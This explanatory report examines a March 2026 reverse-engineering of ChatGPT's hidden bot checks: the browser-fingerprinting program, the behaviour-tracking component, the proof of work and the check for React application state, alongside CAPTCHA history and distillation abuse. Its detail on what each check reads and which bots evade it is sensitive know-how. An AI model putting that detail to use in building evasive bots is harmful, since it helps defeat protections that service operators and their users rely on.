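# The 2026 reverse-engineering analysis of ChatGPT's bot-detection programs

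## How websites check whether a visitor is a bot

On 29 March 2026, the security blog Buchodi published an analysis of hidden programs that run in a visitor's browser when they use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and help decide whether the visitor is a person or a bot (software that uses a website automatically). The post drew attention because Buchodi reported that the programs check the browser and also look for signs that ChatGPT's own web application has started running. A link to the post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, gathered 139 points in about an hour under the title *ChatGPT Won't Let You Type Until Cloudflare Reads Your React State*.

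The analysis dates from March 2026, though some later accounts wrongly place it in May. Penligent's *ChatGPT and Cloudflare Turnstile*, a long review on a security vendor's blog, gives the March date, and the Hacker News thread was posted the same day.

The post's title mentions Cloudflare and React. Cloudflare is a company whose network carries traffic for many websites and filters some of that traffic before it reaches the sites. React is a widely used toolkit for building web pages that behave like apps.

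### From puzzles to silent checks

For years the usual bot check was a puzzle called a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic: a site sets a task that takes a person little effort and a program a lot, which makes it more expensive to register accounts or copy pages at machine speed.

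Distorted-text tests became easier for bots to pass. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built an early system, Gimpy, in 2000, and Yahoo used its distorted words to keep bots out of chat rooms. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) that by 2002 a team at the University of California, Berkeley had software that could read about 30% of the words. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) puts the accuracy of automated tools on distorted text at over 99% by 2014. That year Google introduced its "I'm not a robot" checkbox and gave picture puzzles to visitors who still looked suspicious. Bot operators could also pay people in "CAPTCHA farms" to solve the puzzles.

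Searles and colleagues then had 1,400 paid participants solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds used on popular sites at the time, and compared their performance with that of the best attacks in the research literature.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
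| Google picture puzzle | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha picture puzzle | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

People often cite this study as proof that bots beat humans at CAPTCHAs. It broadly supports that claim, but it didn't test the two head to head. The bot figures come from separate earlier papers, some of them years old, and apply to the puzzle versions those papers tested. The human score for distorted text is also lower than it might be, because the researchers had no answer key and instead measured how often people who saw the same image typed the same thing, including capitalization. Ignoring capitalization raises the range to 73–93%. Bots are still more accurate, and on text they are at least nine times faster.

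Puzzles also drove people away. In a follow-up experiment by the same team, 174 of 574 participants quit before the end, although they were being paid. Those who met the CAPTCHAs while creating an account were more than twice as likely to quit as those who had simply agreed to solve CAPTCHAs. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users of Google's checkbox and picture system, recommended retiring that technology.

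A site that relies on puzzles alone can no longer assume that whoever solves them is human. On 8 September 2026, an OpenAI developer announced that the company's GPT-6 Astra model had solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of CAPTCHA-like tasks, according to Financial News' *'I'm Not a Robot' (OpenAI Astra)* (2026). The game only loosely resembles real checks, since its later levels include drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. Not every strong model does as well on such tasks. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, quotes an account of a powerful Claude model, made by Anthropic, that went back and forth over an odd-one-out picture test until the test expired.

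Websites can focus less on a visitor's answer and more on how the visitor reaches it. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% on clean pages. Success rates dropped when the test page required both a correct answer and clicks and drags consistent with a genuine attempt.

Commercial services had been moving away from visible puzzles for some time. When Searles and colleagues inspected 200 popular websites, they found 12 with CAPTCHA code in the page but no visible puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows visitors no puzzle and gives each visit a score between 0 and 1. 爱范儿 reports that Wikipedia replaced its character puzzles in 2026 with a service that relies mainly on behaviour, and that only about one user in a thousand now sees a picture challenge.

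### What a silent check can look at

A silent check can use only the information available from the browser. Much of that is a browser fingerprint, a set of device and browser traits, such as screen size, fonts and graphics hardware, that together can help recognise a visitor. A bot check can test whether these traits are consistent with each other, without necessarily identifying the visitor. For example, a program that identifies itself as Chrome on a laptop but lacks features that Chrome always has is probably not Chrome.

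The simplest bots use no browser; they send requests to a site and read the text that comes back. Others control a headless browser, which runs without a visible window. Developers routinely use headless browsers to test their own sites. They also suit bot operators because they execute a page's code much as an ordinary browser does, so a check has to find subtler differences to detect them.

Another approach, proof of work, requires the browser to complete a small computation before the site accepts its request. It does not try to tell people from machines. Someone sending one message will hardly notice the delay, but an operator sending a million requests has to pay for a million computations.

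All of this code runs on the visitor's machine, where the visitor can inspect it. Sites therefore use obfuscation, which disguises code or data to slow down anyone who tries to read it. Obfuscation is weaker than encryption with a secret key because the browser has to run the program, so it must also receive whatever is needed to undo the disguise. A patient outsider can often work out what such a program does, as Buchodi did with ChatGPT's.

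### How Turnstile works

Turnstile is Cloudflare's bot check for websites, and it usually runs in the background instead of showing visitors a puzzle. In documentation last updated in August 2026, Cloudflare describes a series of small challenges that gather signals about the visitor or the browser. They are written in JavaScript, the programming language that web pages run. The challenges include proof of work, which uses processing time, and proof of space, which uses memory or storage. Others check for the functions that a real browser provides to web pages, or look for browser quirks and human behaviour. Turnstile adjusts the difficulty for each request.

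The site owner chooses how much of Turnstile's check the visitor sees. In the "managed" form, which Cloudflare recommends, Turnstile may show a checkbox, depending on the apparent risk. A second form never asks the visitor to do anything, and a third is hidden. A site can use any of them without sending its traffic through Cloudflare's network.

Running the challenges is only half the job. Cloudflare's *Get started* guide sets out the rest:

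1. The site owner creates a Turnstile widget and receives two keys, a public one that goes into the web page and a secret one that stays on the site's server.
2. The visitor's browser loads the widget, runs the challenges and receives a token, a string of up to 2,048 characters that serves as evidence that it ran them.
3. The page passes the token to the site's server.
4. The server sends the token to Cloudflare, which confirms that it is genuine or rejects it.

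Each token expires after 300 seconds, and Cloudflare will validate it only once, so a bot operator gains little by stockpiling tokens or reusing one for thousands of requests.

Site owners sometimes skip the fourth step, validating the token on the server, even though Cloudflare calls it mandatory. Turnstile then protects very little, because the server can't detect when a bot submits an old or invented token. The omission is common enough that Cloudflare released a tool to fix it, introduced in *Agents can now set up your website's security with Turnstile Spin* (2026).

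Sites can also choose whether the challenges run while the page loads or only when the visitor is about to submit something, according to Penligent's explanation of Cloudflare's documentation. Cloudflare recommends the delayed start for forms with several steps and for checks that only some visitors need.

Cloudflare also says that Turnstile does not access, store or transmit users' communications, form entries or other page inputs. According to Penligent's summary, its privacy terms list the visitor's IP address, the text a browser sends to identify itself, the pattern it follows when setting up an encrypted connection, and the site where the check runs. Cloudflare says it uses this data only to detect bots. These are the company's own descriptions, and they give only general categories. For example, Cloudflare says that Turnstile tests for browser quirks but not which ones.

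### How a React page starts up

Buchodi's main finding depends on how modern web pages load. A page built with React often reaches the browser in two stages.

The site's server first generates the page as HTML, the markup language that describes headings, boxes and buttons, and sends it to the browser. The browser can display this at once, so the page soon looks finished. But buttons that depend on React do nothing yet, because the code that responds to clicks has not started.

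Then the browser downloads and runs the site's JavaScript. In a step called hydration, React matches each part of the HTML already on the screen to the code responsible for it and connects the two. After that, the buttons respond and React can change the page without fetching a new one.

ChatGPT's website works this way. In July, performance.dev (2026) examined how the site is built and found that it uses React 19 with React Router 7, a companion tool that decides which screen to show and fetches its data, and that the server streams the HTML. The box where visitors type their messages is also a JavaScript component, a text editor called ProseMirror.

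A website can check for application state, which here means data that exists in a page only once the site's own code has started running there, such as which screen is open, what the router fetched for it, and whether start-up has finished. A simple bot that downloads ChatGPT's HTML without executing the JavaScript gets the page's text but no application state, however well it imitates the traits of a real browser. Penligent distinguishes a client that looks like Chrome from one that has actually started this particular app. A headless browser can start the app too, so this kind of check mainly makes bots slower and more expensive to run. Cloudflare does not mention application state in its overview of Turnstile, which is partly why Buchodi's report of such a check surprised people.

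### What OpenAI says in public

OpenAI says in *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT*, a help-centre page, that it uses CAPTCHAs to reduce bot activity and spam and to keep the service fast and available. Users may see game-like puzzles on the web and in the iPhone and Android apps. OpenAI considers an occasional puzzle normal, but advises anyone who sees them constantly to turn off any VPN (a service that hides a user's own IP address), look for browser extensions that interfere with the page, and try a private window. Users who still get a puzzle with every message can send support a screenshot, because each puzzle has an identifier that staff can use to investigate the cause.

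OpenAI also publicly acknowledges Cloudflare's role. Its page *Why am I getting "Sorry, you have been blocked" Error?* attributes that message to Cloudflare, which can block an IP address after suspicious activity. Possible triggers include using a VPN and connecting from a "high-risk area". OpenAI suggests turning off the VPN, connecting from somewhere else, or waiting. OpenAI's *Network recommendations for ChatGPT errors on web and apps* lists Cloudflare's challenge domain among the addresses that company networks should allow.

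ChatGPT shows a different message, "Unusual Activity Detected", when traffic resembles automated behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT Error Messages*. The first advice there again concerns VPNs, and users who run no bots or automation tools can report the problem.

The same person can encounter different bot checks in different versions of ChatGPT. In *Windows Client Issuing Cloudflare Challenge*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user described a Cloudflare check that kept appearing in the Windows app and would not complete by itself. The user saw no such check in the web or mobile versions, and asked whether the Windows app ran it at every launch and normally completed it without displaying it.

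OpenAI's help pages cover the puzzles, blocks and error messages that a visitor can see. They do not describe the programs that run unseen, and none of them mentions Sentinel, the name used in ChatGPT's own web code for the system behind those programs.

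## What the analysis examined and found

Buchodi's 29 March 2026 post, *ChatGPT Won't Let You Type Until Cloudflare Reads Your React State*, reports that Sentinel runs three checks in a visitor's browser. A hidden program collects facts about the browser, the connection and the ChatGPT page. A component called the Signal Orchestrator records how the visitor types, moves the pointer and scrolls. The browser must also complete a proof of work.

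Most of the post is about the hidden program. Buchodi calls it Turnstile, the name of a Cloudflare product, but some readers doubt that Cloudflare wrote it, so this report calls it the fingerprinting program.

ChatGPT almost certainly runs checks of this general kind. On the day of the post, a Hacker News user, MyNameIsNickT, who said they worked on OpenAI's Integrity team, wrote that "these checks" help protect the company's products from abuse. They told a reader that logged-in users face the checks too. The account was new, and a few readers wondered whether it was genuine. MyNameIsNickT didn't confirm any of the technical details, so the evidence for those comes almost entirely from Buchodi's own work.

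### The author, the sample and the method

Buchodi publishes alone, and the directory of the publishing platform Ghost lists one contributor to the blog. *What the Transsion Telemetry Research Means for Mobile Security*, an article NowSecure published later in 2026, credits Buchodi as a guest author and "independent security researcher". It covers the data that Transsion phones send back to the company. Buchodi used a similar approach in that study, taking apart the software on the user's device to read traffic that looks unreadable from outside. Buchodi also told readers how to reproduce the result from the phone's own software. For ChatGPT, Buchodi published the findings and an outline of the method but no dataset of the captured programs, so outsiders can't recount the properties or look for exceptions.

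The ChatGPT material came from 32 people who had agreed to let Buchodi observe their traffic. Their browsers had received 377 copies of the fingerprinting program. Buchodi reformatted the Sentinel code, which is sent to every visitor in a hard-to-read form, and worked through it by hand to learn how it handled those programs. Buchodi did the decoding offline, on captured copies.

Buchodi reports that all 377 programs decoded, and Penligent notes that Buchodi checked the decoding method on 50 samples. A wrong guess about how the programs were disguised would have produced gibberish rather than the names of dozens of real browser functions in a sensible order. The names on Buchodi's list are therefore probably real, though nobody else has published the same list.

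The program collects facts in the browser, and the server decides what to do with them. Buchodi observed traffic and decoded it offline, which could not reveal how the server makes that decision. A decoded program does not contain how much each fact counts, or whether a missing value leads to a refusal, an extra puzzle or nothing at all. Finding that out would require comparing how the server treats different results, a test the analysis did not include.

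The 377 programs came from 32 people, about 12 each, and programs sent to the same person within a short period are likely to resemble each other. The number of people is therefore a better guide than the number of programs to how much variation Buchodi could have seen. If OpenAI had sent a different version to a random 5% of users, the chance that none of the 32 people received it would be about 19% (0.95^32). For a version sent to 10% of users, the chance falls to about 3%. The sample is good evidence about what most users received at that time, but weak evidence about anything OpenAI may have been testing on a small share of them.

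The 32 people may not have been typical users. People who let a security researcher watch their traffic may well use unusual browsers or settings, and the published figures do not break the group down by country, browser or account type.

### Browser and device traits

ChatGPT's server sends the fingerprinting program again for every message, as about 28,000 characters of scrambled text that change on each request. *Cloudflare Reads Your React State Before You Can Type* (2026), a commentary published the day after Buchodi's post, repeats that figure. The scrambled text contains bytecode, compact instructions that the Sentinel code carries out one after another. Although the text changes, Buchodi found the same 55 properties in all 377 programs, counting as a property any named item in the browser that a program can read or use.

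Most of the list concerns the browser and the device, and most of those items would be familiar to anyone who works on bot detection. The program uses WebGL, the browser's 3D drawing feature, to read the maker and model of the graphics chip. It reads the screen's width, height and colour depth, and how much of the screen is not taken up by the taskbar or menu bar. It also reads the number of processor cores, the approximate amount of memory, the number of simultaneous touches the screen can register, and the names the browser reports for the operating system and the browser's maker.

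A web page can't request a complete list of installed fonts, so the program adds a piece of invisible text to the page, measures the space it takes up and removes it. The same words in a font of the same name come out at slightly different sizes on different systems, so the measurement gives the program some information about the machine.

A related group of entries covers operations that add an element to a page, style it, hide it and remove it. These operations require a browser that can lay out a page, but they return no information about the visitor. A program that only imitates a browser may correctly report its screen width and still fail to lay out a line of text.

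The last group of browser checks concerns storage. The program checks how much data the browser would let the site keep on the device and how much the site already uses. Buchodi also reports that the program saves a fingerprint value in local storage, where data remains after the page closes, so the site could read it on a later visit from the same browser.

Penligent warns against treating that stored value as a general feature of Turnstile. Cloudflare says a separate Turnstile feature, Ephemeral IDs, can recognise a device for a few days without cookies or browser storage. This supports the warning, since Turnstile does not need local storage for that purpose and the stored value may be specific to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Cookie policy* mentions identifiers kept in local storage as one of several technologies it groups under the word "cookies", but does not connect them with bot checks.

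Each of these traits alone reveals very little about a person; millions of people, for example, have eight processor cores. Combined, the graphics chip, screen, fonts and hardware greatly reduce the number of people who match, so a browser fingerprint is useful for recognition as well as for bot detection. In the Hacker News discussion under Nick's comment, one reader treated only the graphics, screen and font information as identifying and called the rest of the list integrity checks, "not really identifying in any way". That seems right for the operations that build and remove page elements, but it is less convincing for the visitor's IP address, which is also on the list.

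### Edge data

Cloudflare's network adds five pieces of edge data, or facts about the connection, before a request reaches ChatGPT's server. They are the visitor's IP address, city, region, latitude and longitude.

The coordinates are less precise than they sound. Cloudflare's *Available Managed Transforms*, a guide to the details a site can have added to each request, describes them as location information for the visitor's IP address. They come from looking up that address in a database, not from a phone's GPS, so someone using a VPN appears to be wherever the VPN's server is. A site owner has to switch these location details on. A later version of the guide also includes the postal code and time zone, which are not in Buchodi's list.

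Cloudflare adds these details to the visitor's request after it leaves the browser, so it isn't obvious how a program in the browser could read them. Cloudflare's *Configuring IP geolocation* says that the country code added this way is not visible to visitors in the site's response. For the fingerprinting program to find a city or an IP address in the page, ChatGPT's server would have to copy it there.

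The server does this for at least the IP address, as a cybersecurity reporter noticed more than three months before Buchodi's post. In the newsletter *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share*, Hakan (2025) describes reading archived copies of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by public link. The HTML contained an IP address labeled "cfConnectingIp", the same label that Buchodi later found in the fingerprinting program.

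Hakan at first suspected that the pages were leaking the IP addresses of the people who had written the conversations. A colleague, Christo Buschek, tested this by sharing a conversation and opening the link twice, once normally and once through a VPN. The address in the page changed to match, so each visitor received only their own. Hakan had by then examined more than 8,000 archived pages and found 145 different addresses in them. These appeared to belong to the Wayback Machine, the web archive that had opened the pages to save them.

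This is the strongest outside support for any part of Buchodi's list, because Hakan was looking for something else and had no idea that a bot check might be involved. But it confirms only one of the five entries, and only on pages for shared conversations. It also doesn't establish the purpose, since Hakan did not know why the address was there. OpenAI has other uses for this sort of information. Its *Cookie policy* lists cookies on chatgpt.com whose names refer to the city and country of the visitor's IP address, and it labels their purpose "Service functionality", while it labels Cloudflare's cookies "Security". The fingerprinting program may be reading values that OpenAI had put in the page for another reason.

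Buchodi's explanation for the check is that these values exist only when a request has come through Cloudflare. A bot that reached ChatGPT's servers by another route would have missing or inconsistent values. This is plausible, but a bot that opens the page normally gets an address and a city too, so edge data alone can do little to separate bots from people.

OpenAI could already know a user's IP address and rough location, because a server always receives the IP address of whatever connects to it and can estimate the location from that address. Buchodi found that the fingerprinting program gathers the same facts again inside the browser and combines them with the device's traits.

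### Application state

The smallest group on Buchodi's list has three entries, all belonging to ChatGPT's own web application. They are why the post drew so much attention.

One is the router context, a record that React Router keeps about the open screen. Another is loader data, which Penligent explains is the React Router documentation's term for the data that a screen's loading functions return and the router passes to the screen. On a page that lists past conversations, for instance, the list might come from loader data. The remaining entry, client bootstrap, is specific to ChatGPT and refers to the data that the application uses to start up.

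The program's other checks could run on any website, because details such as screen size, number of processor cores and city don't depend on which page a visitor has opened. A bot could therefore supply convincing values for all of them without loading ChatGPT's page. For example, it might run only the bot check, inside an imitation browser that reports a believable screen and graphics chip. The three entries would then be missing because the ChatGPT application would not be running.

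Buchodi concludes that these entries exist only when ChatGPT's React application has fully rendered and hydrated, meaning that React has taken over the server's HTML. Penligent has "Medium to High" confidence that ChatGPT's checks inspect application state, and considers this the most important part of the research.

The names make it very likely that the program looks for signs of ChatGPT's application, but Buchodi's further conclusion, that those signs prove start-up has finished, is less certain. Hakan found edge data in the HTML of archived pages, which means that ChatGPT's server writes at least some data into a page before React takes over. If the client bootstrap data arrives the same way, finding it would show that the right page had loaded, but would be weaker evidence of how far the application had got. The router context and loader data could have a similar origin. Distinguishing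 these cases would require stopping the page at different moments and recording which entries were already present, and Buchodi does not report such a test.

It is also unclear whether the programs only check that loader data exists or also read its contents, which depend on the screen. Its existence would be enough for a start-up check.

### Fifty-five properties or forty-six

Buchodi gives the total as 55 properties, and later accounts, including Penligent's, repeat that figure. But the groups in the post add up to 46: 38 entries in six browser groups (8, 8, 5, 4, 8 and 5), five pieces of edge data and three of application state.

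The post does not account for the other nine. Some properties may not have fitted any of the groups, or Buchodi may have counted some names more than once. Nobody else can check this without the decoded programs. The gap casts little doubt on the 46 entries Buchodi names, but it makes the total of 55 less reliable.

A second problem with the total is that it mixes different kinds of thing. To learn the model of a graphics chip, a program has to create a drawing area, switch on the 3D feature, request an extension and then ask its question. Buchodi's list includes the steps as well as the answer. Sorting the 46 entries by what they do gives this result:

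| Group | Entries | Facts about the device, connection or page | Browser functions and other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Screen | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hardware | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fonts | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Page elements | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Storage | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Edge data | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Application state | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 25 | 21 |

The sorting involves some judgement. All four font entries count as steps, for example, although together they produce a measurement that describes the device. But any reasonable sorting would give a number of separate facts much closer to 25 than to 55. Some of the 25 also overlap, such as the full height of a screen and its usable height, which usually differ by the size of a taskbar.

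The "55 properties" include an IP address and a location, but they amount to fewer than 55 pieces of personal information and are more ordinary than the number may suggest.

### How the results travel with a message

When the fingerprinting program finishes, it packs its results into a single piece of text, called the token, and disguises them. The browser sends the token with the visitor's message, in a field whose name includes both "Sentinel" and "Turnstile". By Buchodi's account, the token carries the collected results themselves for the server to examine, rather than just a confirmation that the visitor passed. The disguise on both the program and its results is weak because the key is sent in the same traffic.

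### Typing, pointer and scrolling behaviour

The Signal Orchestrator tracks the visitor's behaviour on the page over time, whereas the fingerprinting program collects its data at a single moment. Buchodi found 36 properties in the Orchestrator that record this behaviour, including keystroke timing, pointer speed, scrolling patterns, pauses and pasting.

A person typing a question speeds up, hesitates, corrects words and reaches for the mouse, while a simple scripted bot enters the whole text at once and submits it. The difference is easy to see in the timing, and running in a genuine browser does not by itself give a bot human timing. The component therefore complements the other checks, which a genuine browser can pass whoever is controlling it.

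But people also behave in ways that look mechanical. One user in the MyNameIsNickT thread described regularly pasting very long texts into ChatGPT to have them summarised. Judged only by its timing, this looks like a script, because a lot of text arrives at once without key presses. Pasting alone can't count as strong evidence of a bot, or ChatGPT would be blocking one of its most common uses.

Typing rhythm can also help to recognise a particular person, which is an old idea. A participant in the discussion under Nick's comment recalled that the novelist Michael Crichton published a program in *Creative Computing* magazine that checked how a user typed as well as the words. The participant considered this an unreliable way to identify people, because a bandaged finger or an apple in one hand changes how someone types, but conceded that it is much easier to tell a person from a machine, which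 is all a bot check needs to do.

Buchodi's description establishes that the Signal Orchestrator is built to record 36 properties of timing and movement. Buchodi does not report finding the text of anyone's messages among them, and does not say how long the records are kept or how the server uses them.

### The proof of work

Outside evidence for the remaining check is easier to find. In *Sentinel.openai.com cookie appearing and disappearing without my intervention on chrome*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether an unfamiliar cookie from a Sentinel address meant that malware had infected two computers. Someone replied that it was OpenAI's bot protection and compared the proof of work to the computation behind blockchain mining. The reply cites no source, and the thread doesn't show whether the person who wrote it worked for OpenAI, but it matches Buchodi's account of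 Sentinel on both points.

To solve this type of puzzle, the browser tries one number after another in a fixed calculation until the result falls below a target, as in cryptocurrency mining. Failed attempts don't bring it closer to the answer, so the number of attempts depends on luck, though a lower target makes the average search longer. The server can check the answer with a single calculation.

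ChatGPT's version takes very little computation. Buchodi reports that browsers solved 72% of the puzzles in under 5 milliseconds. If every browser were equally fast and every puzzle equally hard, the chance that a search lasts longer than a time *t* would be e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average time. Since the other 28% of searches took at least 5 milliseconds, the average would be about 4 milliseconds, and only one search in a hundred would last longer than 18 milliseconds. An old phone would take longer than this estimate, but most people still wouldn't notice the delay.

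The user in the MyNameIsNickT thread who pasted long texts noticed the computer's fans speeding up for about five seconds afterwards, and wondered whether a proof of work linked to the text's length was responsible. Five seconds is more than a thousand times the estimated average. The cause is more likely to be something else, such as the work of displaying so much text, unless ChatGPT sets far harder puzzles for long texts, which nothing in Buchodi's findings suggests.

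Buchodi found that the proof of work also collects 25 fields of browser details, so it acts as a second, smaller fingerprint. Another seven items are detection flags, each set to one if the browser shows a particular sign and zero if it does not. All seven were zero in each of the 100 samples Buchodi examined.

The flags more likely stayed at zero because of the choice of sample than because they do nothing. The traffic came from consenting people who were using ChatGPT themselves, and a flag meant for bots should stay at zero for them. Even a flag that came on in 1% of visits would be missing from 100 independent samples more than a third of the time. To learn what the flags respond to, Buchodi would have needed traffic from bots as well. Buchodi concludes that the proof of work adds some computation but is not the main defence, and the solving times support that view regardless of what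 the flags do.

### Replication and later changes

No independent replication of the analysis is known, and the articles that followed mostly repeated it. *Cloudflare Reads Your React State Before You Can Type* repeats the figures without new tests. Penligent, which gives the most careful outside reading, compares Buchodi's findings with public documentation but reports no captured traffic of its own. Several articles quote the figure of 377 programs, but they all rely on Buchodi's original observation.

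Other sources support only some of these findings. The forum thread supports the claim that Sentinel exists and uses proof of work, and Hakan's newsletter supports the claim that ChatGPT's pages contain an IP address. Buchodi's report is the only source for the Signal Orchestrator's 36 properties, the stored fingerprint value and the application-state check. Someone with the right skills could test these claims, since every visitor's browser receives the code, but a new test would examine the code ChatGPT sends that day and could not recreate the programs of March 2026.

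Later documents show that some of the setup around the programs has stayed the same. In August 2026, OpenAI still told company network managers to allow Cloudflare's challenge address. A July examination by performance.dev found that the site still ran on React Router, so the application still had a router context and loader data that a program could check for.

The fingerprinting program may no longer look for them. The server sends a new copy of the program with every message, so whoever maintains it can add or remove a check without the visitor installing anything or seeing any difference on the page.

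## The case for the checks: protecting a costly free service

Most of the public case for ChatGPT's checks comes from two Hacker News comments by MyNameIsNickT, who gave their name as Nick. The only evidence that Nick works at OpenAI is their own statement, but the argument does not depend on who made it.

### What Nick said

Nick described the checks as protection against bots, fraud and scraping (automated copying of material from a service). Nick wrote that a "big reason" for the investment is to keep ChatGPT available for free and without a login. ChatGPT runs on GPUs, specialised chips that OpenAI has in limited supply, and Nick's team wants them to serve real users.

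Nick also said that OpenAI monitors how the checks affect those users. It tracks how long the page takes to load, how long people wait for an answer to begin, and how much data the page sends. Nick said the effect is negligible for most people, and only "a very small percentage" may see a slight delay. The team also keeps evaluating the checks' precision to reduce how often people are mistaken for bots.

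Nick gave no figures for any of this, so outsiders can't tell how many bots the checks stop or how many people they delay. Precision, the share of flagged visits that really come from bots, would not be enough to show how many people are delayed. Suppose a site receives a million visits, 5% of them from bots, and its check flags 90% of the bots and 1% of the people. It then flags 45,000 bots and 9,500 people. Its precision is about 83%, but all 9,500 people still run into an extra check or an error message. On a service as large as ChatGPT, a very small percentage can be a lot of people.

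### Why free answers attract resellers

Sending out another copy of an existing web page costs very little, but a chatbot has to generate each answer, which takes GPU time. OpenAI charges for this when other companies' software uses its models through an API, an interface for programs, but its website also offers answers for free. One participant in the thread under Nick's comment had "no doubt" that many people automate the website to get a "free ChatGPT pseudo-API". Anyone who does so on a large scale can resell the answers for less than OpenAI charges.

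This business is profitable if an answer costs less to obtain than customers will pay for it. So a check can be worth having even if some bots get past it, as long as getting past it costs more than the answer sells for.

Resale prices are very low, which helps OpenAI here. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, describes services called relays, or "transfer stations", that pass requests from customers in China to American models. The ten cheapest had median discounts of 94% to 98% off the official price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, which at about 7 yuan to the dollar is just under 2 cents for each dollar's worth. (Lenhard describes this as 13 cents of usage for every dollar spent, apparently by mistake: 0.13 is the price in yuan of one dollar's worth of credit.)

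At that rate, an answer worth 1 cent at the official price sells for about 0.02 cents. Suppose an operator rents processor cores at 4 cents an hour. A proof of work that takes 4 milliseconds, roughly the average estimated from Buchodi's figures, costs the operator about 0.000004 cents, which is too little to be a deterrent. Keeping a full browser busy for ten seconds costs about 0.011 cents, more than half of the sale price, and the operator still has to pay for accounts and internet addresses. These inputs are illustrative, but they suggest why OpenAI might care more about making bots load the whole ChatGPT application than about making them solve a proof of work.

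One participant doubted that answers are expensive, since AI companies also claim that an extra answer costs little and that most of the money goes into training. But if GPUs are scarce, bots do harm even when each answer is cheap. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time to deal with a request is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of requests the system can handle per second and λ is the number that arrive. If people use 70% of the capacity and bots add another 20%, the spare capacity falls from 30% to 10% and the average time triples. Real GPU clusters process many requests together and behave less simply, but bots can still slow a busy service by much more than their share of its traffic.

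OpenAI could avoid much of the problem by ending free access or requiring everyone to log in. Another participant recalled that ChatGPT's first users had to sign up and verify a phone number, and considered fingerprinting "the lesser evil". This is a strong argument for the checks, because a visitor who has not logged in has no account to limit or ban, and OpenAI can judge them by little except their connection, browser and behaviour.

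### How much abuse companies report

Lenhard encountered the problem while working on an AI gateway, a service that connects customers to AI models. People first created accounts in bulk to collect free credit, and later abused the company's support chatbot, which was much like free ChatGPT because people could use it without paying. Lenhard also heard of companies losing millions of dollars a day, but that figure is second-hand, and the article appeared on a security vendor's blog.

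The largest published numbers concern distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published a month before Buchodi's post, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. The three companies had not responded when TechInformed reported the accusation.

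Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June letter to two US senators. It said that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to 蕃新聞's Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese labs and put one campaign at 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's coverage.

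The April-to-June campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which many people reach in an ordinary working day. Some accounts may have been used more heavily than others, but a simple daily limit could still miss much of such a campaign. To catch it, a company has to look for links between accounts or signs of automation, and a browser check can provide some evidence of both.

OpenAI has reported similar activity on its own services. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt that began in early July to extract its models' internal reasoning. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that the campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass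 used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

OpenAI later gave a better idea of the everyday scale of the problem. In November it said that it bans coordinated accounts by the thousand, and in some weeks by the tens of thousands, with a marked rise over the summer, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI said it wanted copiers to get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost, which is also the economic reasoning behind the browser checks. But the number of bans depends on how hard OpenAI looks as well as on how much abuse there is, and it includes any accounts banned by mistake.

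Together these reports make it very likely that organised groups run AI accounts by the tens of thousands, but they offer much less evidence about ChatGPT's free web page. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It lists the main routes as APIs, cloud providers, services that bundle several models, and the relays. A check in ChatGPT's web page does not affect requests sent through an API. OpenAI also relies, at least in part, on other defences against the copying of its models' reasoning. In its internal tests, such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

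Nobody has published the share of free ChatGPT traffic that came from bots in March 2026, with and without the checks. Those figures would test Nick's argument most directly.

### Why check customers who pay?

The aim of protecting a free service does not obviously explain why OpenAI also checks its paying customers. One subscriber told Nick that their team spent well over $2,000 a month on OpenAI subscriptions but often had trouble using ChatGPT through a VPN. They had assumed that logging in and paying would be enough to prevent this.

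When another reader asked about logged-in users, MyNameIsNickT replied that the reason for checking them was "basically the same", and that a login is one useful signal but "doesn't fully prevent automation, account abuse, or other malicious traffic".

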